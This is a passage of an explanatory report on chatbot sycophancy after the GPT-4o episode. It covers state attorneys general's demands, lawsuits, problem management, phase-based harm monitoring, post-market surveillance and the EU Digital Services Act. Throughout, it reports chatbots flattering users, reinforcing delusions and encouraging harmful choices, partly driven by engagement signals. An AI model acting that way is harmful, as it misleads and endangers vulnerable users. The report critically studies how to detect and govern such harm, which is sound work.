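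None of these studies measured users' health, so they cannot show how long the grief lasted or whether people were better off six months later. The volunteers in Zhao and colleagues' trial became slightly less lonely without AI assistants, but they mostly used AI for practical tasks. OpenAI could have learned a lot by following a sample of GPT-4o's last users, with their consent, and offering support to those who were struggling. Leaving GPT-4o in place would have avoided the grief, but people would have continued to use a model that was worse at recognising a crisis.

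### What 42 attorneys general asked for

The company took these measures voluntarily, and none of them informed people that a chatbot might have harmed them. Forty-two attorneys general (2025) of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies on 9 December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They cited several deaths, hospitalisations for psychosis and cases of domestic violence, and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to 16 safeguards.

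Several of the safeguards closely resemble the way companies handle a security breach:

- Companies should publish "detection and response timelines" for these outputs, for example "response within 24 hours for high-risk outputs". They should also log incidents publicly, along with what they did about them.
- They should "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who may have received harmful outputs of this kind.
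- They should make named executives responsible for these outputs, and tie safety to staff performance measures as well as growth or revenue.
- If a company cannot stem dangerous outputs, it should recall the product using "well-documented recall procedures with provable track records of success".

The attorneys general model recalls on consumer safety, and a footnote cites the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall checklist. They do not mention security breaches.

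There is a good case for these demands because a response deadline can run from detection, so it works even if nobody knows when the harm began. A published deadline would have required someone at OpenAI to decide quickly whether the strange emails Altman received in March 2025 described a high risk, and to record the decision.

Making named people responsible would help for a similar reason. An executive who had to approve the April 2025 update by name, and whose bonus depended partly on safety, might have given the testers' doubts more weight than the favourable user ratings. The attorneys general also asked companies to separate revenue decisions from safety decisions, which addresses the same temptation to put user approval ahead of safety.

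Notifying users may be the most valuable of the demands, because people often mistake flattery for fair advice. A user who learned that the model had a known tendency to take their side could reconsider a decision before it was too late to reverse it. Relatives who saw the notice could also cite it when raising concerns with the user.

### Deciding who was exposed, and since when

After a data breach, a company can usually work out whom to notify, because each customer's record was either in the stolen file or not. Affected customers can then change a password or watch their bank accounts. But users are exposed to a model's sycophancy to varying degrees, and they have no equally obvious way to respond.

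The letter defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including outputs that make the chatbot seem human. Any factual mistake would qualify. A company that followed this definition literally would have to notify almost all of its users almost all the time, and users would soon stop reading the notices.

A company could instead set a minimum exposure for notifying users. Suppose it notifies everyone who has received at least 20 sycophantic answers in 90 days, and 5% of its chatbot's answers are sycophantic. Someone who sends 30 messages a day would receive about 135 such answers and get a notice, while someone who sends five messages a week would receive about three and get none.

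The company needs an automated grader to count the flattering answers. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, the rule would mostly identify people who use the chatbot a lot. A heavy user whose chatbot never flattered them would still collect about 54 flags in 90 days and receive a notice. Counting also ignores what the answers said, so twenty compliments on a poem would trigger a notice, while one answer that encouraged someone to stop taking their medication would not.

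Choosing a starting date is just as difficult. OpenAI could have notified everyone who used GPT-4o between 24 and 29 April about the April 2025 update, but exposure to the general tendency began with each user's first conversation. If a company counted only from the date it started measuring, it would have fewer people to notify the later it started. Looking further back would require old conversations, which the company may have deleted to protect privacy, and a machine would have to read everything that remained.

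A notice would also need careful wording. A person who believes that somebody is trying to silence a conscious chatbot might read a warning from its maker as proof. The letter contains no suggestions for such cases, and a company would be wise to test several versions with clinicians before sending one to millions of people.

A workable rule might require a company that finds a serious fault to notify all users and personally contact the few whose conversations show clear signs of harm. This would borrow from breach notification without requiring the company to determine every user's exposure.

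A company can withdraw a chatbot much faster than a manufacturer can collect faulty toasters, but a recall works best when one product is worse than its alternatives, as GPT-4o arguably was. If every available model is sycophantic to some degree, a company that cannot curb this would have to withdraw its chatbot altogether, causing the kind of distress that followed GPT-4o's retirement on a far larger scale. Demanding a recall is still useful as a threat because it gives the company a reason to reduce sycophancy.

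### State lawsuits

The letter was a request, though the attorneys general warned that ignoring it might break state law. On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The subpoena demanded records on subjects including sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged.

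Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, filed early in 2026, as the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, on 1 June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims in parallel.

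The eight states mainly claim that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. They treat the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency. A deception claim partly avoids the problem of dating when a user's decline began, because it depends on what the company knew and what it told the public, and advertisements have publication dates.

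Florida also accuses OpenAI of negligence, selling a defectively designed product, failing to warn users and creating a public nuisance. The state defines a nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. Of these claims, nuisance comes closest to describing an ongoing condition. The state has to show that the harm is continuing and that the defendant is responsible, and a court can then order the defendant to end the harm rather than restore an earlier state. It is unclear whether a court will accept that a chatbot can be a nuisance.

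Florida asks for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and court orders against the practices it describes. It does not ask the court to order a recall or require OpenAI to notify users whom ChatGPT may already have harmed. An order to warn of the risks would mainly protect future users.

OpenAI disputes that it has neglected safety. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules.

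For individuals, compensation depends more on private suits. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four in San Francisco on the same day the eight states sued. These followed a dozen earlier suits, many of which are now combined in one California proceeding. Each plaintiff has to persuade a court that ChatGPT contributed to a particular person's harm, which OpenAI denies in the Raine case. Research trials and surveys have not settled whether ChatGPT contributes to such harm among users in general, so individual cases will probably depend on chat logs and medical records. People who deleted their conversations or never saw a doctor will find it harder to prove their claims.

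Litigation is also slow. States sued Meta over children's safety in 2023, and the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement only in August 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida filed its complaint 13 months after the April rollback and more than three months after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT. If Florida wins, the court will have to decide whether to count violations by advertisement, user, harmful conversation or some other unit. If it counts users or harmful conversations, OpenAI and the state would still have to work out who was exposed.

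## Permanent monitoring programmes in place of closed incidents

A chatbot's tendency to flatter its users can continue after both the incident response and any lawsuits have ended. Other fields have long managed harms they could not end. IT departments keep records of faults they cannot fix, health agencies track diseases that never disappear, and drug companies review the safety of a medicine for as long as they sell it. People have only begun to try these methods on AI.

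### Incidents and problems in IT departments

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance for running IT services, separates incident management from problem management. Splunk's *IT/ITIL Problem Management* explains that incident management restores service quickly, while problem management looks for causes to make further incidents rarer and milder. If a payroll system crashes every month, staff restart it and close that month's incident, but the problem, whatever makes the system crash, stays open from one month to the next.

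ITIL's fourth edition divides problem management into three phases, according to a trade article by Tedder. In problem identification, staff log problems, which they often find by searching old incident records for patterns, as IT Process Maps' *Problem Management* recommends. In problem control they analyse the problems and write down workarounds, and in error control they consider permanent fixes. A problem with a diagnosis and a workaround becomes a "known error", according to Atlassian's *Problem management*.

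Problem management needs neither an onset nor a known good state, because a problem record starts when somebody opens it and a workaround can become the lasting answer. According to the software company BMC, a problem that is impossible or too expensive to fix remains a known error, and staff apply the workaround whenever a related incident occurs. But Atlassian counts a problem as closed only when it can no longer cause an incident.

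A problem record for sycophancy in ChatGPT might have run as follows. The record is invented, although most of the events in it happened.

| When | What the team enters | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Emails from users who believe ChatGPT is revealing mysteries to them | Identified |
| Late April 2025 | The GPT-4o update, as a linked incident; the new system prompt, as a workaround | Under analysis, although the rollback closes the incident |
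| May 2025 | Suspected causes, including the thumbs-up signal; a first measured baseline | Under analysis |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's milder flattery; distress among users who lost GPT-4o, as a side effect | Known error |
| October 2025 | The goal of 5% more daily users, as a pressure that could undo the improvement | Known error |
| February 2026 | The retirement of GPT-4o, and of any workaround that only it needed | Known error |

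With such a record, the people who approved the April update would have had a list of earlier complaints to consult when the testers said the model felt off. The record would also have stayed open after the rollback ended the incident. BMC advises defining the symptoms and context that each workaround applies to. Following that advice, the team would have had to write down that the April prompt change addressed obvious flattery and might do little for a user with a growing delusion.

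Sycophancy fits the process imperfectly because IT staff usually look for one root cause and sycophancy has several. A team would probably need a separate linked record for each cause, with its own workaround.

Atlassian also recommends starting problem work only once the incident is no longer urgent, and setting time limits to keep the cost down. It admits that in some teams the backlog is "where problem issues go to die". The advice makes sense for a crashed server, but a slow harm may never have an urgent stage, so the work could wait indefinitely behind more pressing jobs.

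### Six phases borrowed from epidemics

A problem record tracks a fault inside one organisation, while health agencies track how common a disease is in a whole population and whether it is spreading. During COVID-19 the agencies rarely had exact figures, so governments divided the situation into phases and matched their measures to each one.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, the paper in which Chen and colleagues warned against reading risk from incident counts, proposes six phases for a type of AI harm:

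1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody could detect one.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use of the system, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level, and attempts to reduce it have not worked.
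5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them rarer and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild, although some risk remains.

None of these phases is "closed", and a harm can move backwards, for example from mitigated to unmitigated if a safeguard stops working. Chen and colleagues suggest that regulators simply monitor harms in the first two phases and send investigators when a harm is expanding rapidly or has become endemic without controls. They also propose "persistence checks", which would flag a harm that stays in a worrying phase, such as endemic, over several assessments.

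To assign a phase, the researchers start with reports from the AI Incident Database. They move each report back towards the date when the incident probably happened, divide the number of reports by a measure of how much people use the technology, and remove the effect of media attention. They then check how many standard deviations the month's risk is from its long-run average and whether it has been rising over three months. For self-driving cars, a risk that is not rising counts as endemic and unmitigated if it is at least 0.3 standard deviations above average, and as endemic and mitigated if it is within 0.3 standard deviations of the average.

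These rules share a weakness with any baseline that comes from the harm's own history. A harm that had been equally bad since records began, as sycophancy could easily have been, would stay close to its average, so the rules would usually label it "mitigated" even if nobody had done anything about it.

### Testing the phases on cars and deepfakes

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Chen and colleagues could therefore check whether phases inferred from news reports matched those inferred from the mandatory reports. The news-based database contained no incidents in more than half of the months that both records covered, although the state had recorded at least one collision every month.

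The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%, because some phases are more common than others. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the sources achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was close to 0, so the news reports gave almost no information about the phase. Allowing for a reporting delay did not help much.

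The mileage figures also made it possible to look for a change in the incident rate. The number of incidents in the database was roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues then read the incident reports, using what they knew about the industry. They left out Tesla cars, which had human supervisors, and picked out three events: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. They used these events to identify two of the most important turning points in the mandatory data, both of which the statistics had not shown.

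The researchers argue for expert panels because the same rise in reports could come from more dangerous cars, more cars or more journalists, and somebody who knows the industry can often tell which. Their demonstration is weaker than a real trial because they did not convene a panel, already knew what had happened to Cruise, and by their own account found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was. A fair test would give the news reports to several experts who had not seen the mandatory data and compare their answers.

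Nobody collects mandatory reports on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. The researchers analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They replaced mileage with the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". Risk shifted upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw count of incidents surged, and stayed 0.43 standard deviations above average for 43 months.

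The shift still appeared when the researchers changed their assumptions, but its label depended on judgement as well as data. The six-phase rules classified the deepfake period as endemic and mitigated. Chen and colleagues overrode this and called it unmitigated, because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk at a structural level. Their description was probably the better one. The measure of use is also crude, since people can use a tool without marking it as a favourite on GitHub.

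The two cases differ most in what anyone could do about them. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its tests, and regulators knew which company to contact. Deepfake tools, by contrast, had spread through thousands of anonymous copies. Chatbots are more like the cars in this respect, because a few companies run the most popular ones and can change them quickly.

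Nobody has yet published an assessment of which phase sycophancy or psychological harm from chatbots is in. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that in 2025 chatbots responded badly to more of Americans' conversations about suicide and self-harm than in 2024, but to a smaller share of them. The rising count suggests rapid expansion, while the falling rate suggests a common harm that the companies have started to bring under control. A panel choosing a phase would need both numbers, and the rate depends on data that mostly belong to the companies.

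### Monitoring after a product goes on sale

Regulators can require companies to systematically collect evidence about a product's safety for as long as it is in use. This post-market monitoring is oldest and strictest for medicines, because trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every side effect. EU law requires companies to report on the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks even if nobody has raised a concern. Reports are due every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that.

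The painkiller Vioxx shows why continued monitoring matters for slow harm. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after launch, when a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for over 18 months. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one in a Vioxx patient had little reason to suspect the drug. Finding the effect took a comparison group and a long follow-up.

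If the same schedule had covered GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, the first review would have been due that November, five months before the sycophantic update. The release of GPT-5 would then have started a new schedule. But much of the harm comes from a tendency that carries over from one model to the next, so a schedule for chatbots would work better if it applied to the product rather than to each model.

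Medical AI has features of both medicines and software. The EU's rules on medical devices require manufacturers to collect safety data throughout a device's life and to update a safety report at least yearly for the riskier classes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI device submit a plan of future changes, with the tests each change must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker does not need new permission for each update that follows it. One advantage of using this approach for chatbots is that developers would have to say in advance how they would test an update for sycophancy.

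The evidence that permanent monitoring detects drift in medical AI is limited. Prathapan and colleagues tried a cumulative sum chart on breast cancer images, and it worked well, but only against abrupt shifts. A hospital also eventually learns from a biopsy whether the AI was right, whereas a chatbot company seldom learns whether its advice ended a marriage.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act extends the idea to high-risk AI systems in general. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They must also write a monitoring plan.

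In late 2026 this duty has little practical effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI built into certain regulated products. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the rules that classify those products as high-risk, and set the requirements that providers would monitor compliance with, have been postponed to August 2028.

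The July 2026 amendments also dropped the plan for a harmonised monitoring template, which the Council of the European Union had presented as giving companies more flexibility. The European Commission must instead publish guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Without a shared template, two companies could monitor the same kind of harm in ways that nobody can compare, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do.

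### Yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, is the EU law that comes closest to covering a chatbot's ongoing effect on its users. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their "systemic risks" every year, reduce them and publish the results. An independent auditor checks their compliance. The risks include harm to users' mental well-being, and companies must consider them even if they know of no incident.

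On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of services designated under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The Commission designated it as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million EU search users are only some of its EU users. They think there is a case that the chat function is a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. This matters for gradual failures because someone who talks to ChatGPT about a neighbour every night for six months may never trigger a web search.

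The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, notes in its second yearly report that companies must also assess risks before they launch new functions likely to affect those risks. This requirement could cover a feature such as memory, but it would probably not have covered the April 2025 update, which OpenAI expected to be subtle.

Other companies have been filing these reports for several years, and the yearly cycle does add new risks to the list. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that Google's latest assessments had added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and having unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But Scott and Jahangir also caution that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

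Measurement is the weakest part. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, examined what seven large services had written about risks to public debate and elections. The companies listed many safeguards but gave no baselines, outcome measures or comparison with what would have happened without the safeguards. The groups saw no substantive progress between the first and second rounds of reporting. They did not study mental health, but a report on sycophancy would also be impossible to check without a baseline.

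Audits have not reliably filled the gap. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and the company again refused to verify the age of all its visitors. After FTI criticised X, X hired a different auditor, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The Board describes companies' practices but does not call any of them good or judge compliance.

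The Commission can, however, investigate and fine companies under the DSA, as it did when it fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal and unsafe products. The DSA also lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, which could give outsiders exposure figures they now lack. Nobody will know how well any of this works for ChatGPT until OpenAI has filed at least two assessments.

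### Why slow problems lose attention

Disaster sociologists have a good explanation for why reviews keep recording a harm without reducing it. Turner, in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, examined public inquiries into three major disasters and found that each had a long "incubation" stage, in which warnings accumulated unnoticed. The causes included rigid beliefs inside the organisation, neglect of complaints from outsiders, a tendency to play down emerging danger, and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, adds that organisations filter out warning signs or fail to recognise them, so the trouble keeps growing.

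Parts of the GPT-4o episode look like this. The strange emails of March 2025 were complaints from outsiders, and favourable A/B tests supported the belief that users liked the model because it was good. The April update may also have been a decoy, because it was vivid and easy to reverse, and withdrawing it could make the general tendency seem solved. But these parallels are easy to draw in hindsight. Turner chose cases that had ended in disaster, and plenty of organisations presumably ignore similar signs without harm.

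The review article *Barry Turner* quotes Turner's view that the last error before a disaster is relatively unimportant, because so many other faults have already accumulated. An incident review tends to concentrate on that last error. Turner's theory still assumes that the incubation ends in a visible disaster that gets everyone's attention, but a diffuse harm may never reach that point.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the Challenger disaster explained how people come to accept a danger they can see. The space shuttle broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage looked more like an acceptable risk. No single decision broke the rules, because the standard of what was acceptable had moved a little each time. Vaughan called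 this the normalisation of deviance. A company that resets its sycophancy baseline after every release could come to accept growing sycophancy in the same way, even with good intentions.

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, use the term "creeping crises" for problems that a whole society can see and still fails to address. Public attention to them comes and goes, and the response is never complete. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, observe that nearly every government department now has both a crisis team and a formal system for managing risks. Creeping crises fall between the two. AI companies have a similar gap, since safety tests before release look for what might go wrong and incident response handles what has just gone wrong, so neither team is responsible for a harm that has been going on for a year.

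### Owners and review dates

An obvious remedy is to give each standing problem an owner and a review date. The owner needs enough authority to delay a release and should not have a bonus that depends mainly on user growth. The review date forces a decision even when nothing dramatic has happened, which is when a slow problem would otherwise drop off the agenda.

Normalised deviance also suggests that any decision to accept a harm should expire. Suppose the owner accepts a sycophancy rate of 5% until 1 March because the model is much better at maths. On that date the acceptance lapses, and somebody has to argue for it again in writing, comparing the current rate with the rate on the day the record was opened. OpenAI made a trade of this kind when it went back to the late March version of GPT-4o. That may have been sensible for a week in April, but the decision deserved a review in June.

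Dates and named officers are not enough. Platforms already have both under the DSA, yet Liberties and EPD found that the second round of reports had mostly consolidated the first. A review also needs a measurement that could show the owner is falling short, and a limited set of outcomes. The owner should have to renew the acceptance, tighten the safeguards, declare an incident or close the record, rather than just note the problem. No AI company has reported trying such a rule, so the case for it rests on failures elsewhere.

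### What permanent monitoring costs

The most serious drawback of monitoring for psychological harm is that software scans users' private conversations for signs of illness, with no end date. The July amendments to the AI Act widened companies' permission to process sensitive personal data, but only to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In the EU, a company would need another legal basis to infer mental illness from its users' messages.

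Sampling can reduce the intrusion if the aim is only to measure prevalence. To estimate a share p to within a tenth of its value, 95 times out of 100, a company needs a random sample of about:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × 0.1²)

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania gives a sample size n of about 550,000 users, which is under 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. The company could delete the names before analysing the text. But a new sample every week would cover up to 29 million people in a year, or about 4% of users. The calculation also assumes an error-free classifier.

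A sample cannot protect the people outside it, however. To notice that one person's messages are getting darker over several months, the company has to link that person's conversations. This is the most intrusive kind of monitoring and the only kind that could help the individual. The company could ask users to opt in, but the people most at risk might be the least likely to agree, particularly if they already believe that someone is watching them.

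Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people to stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Suppose a company charts 20 behaviours in each of 10 groups of users, using the cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The 200 charts would give roughly 157 false alarms a year, or three a week. If the chatbot really drifts four times a year, more than 97% of the alarms are false, and after a few months most people would no longer investigate them carefully. Raising h to 8 would reduce the false alarms to about eight a year, which seems worth detecting slow harms slightly later.

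People can also tire of the harm itself. Once a problem has a status such as "known error" or "endemic", it can start to seem normal and acceptable, even though an endemic disease can still kill many people every year.

Permanent monitoring also lacks the urgency of an incident. OpenAI withdrew the April update within about two days of recognising the failure. The March emails may have pointed to a worse harm, but they led only to a request that colleagues look into them. Declaring an incident, unlike adding a line to a problem record, gives a team the right to interrupt other people's work.

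The owner of a standing problem should be able to declare an incident, for instance when a harm exceeds its tolerated rate. NIST's 2025 guidance leaves room for this. The response team would then have a task it could finish, such as bringing the rate back under the limit within two weeks. The problem record would stay open, with its next review date unchanged.
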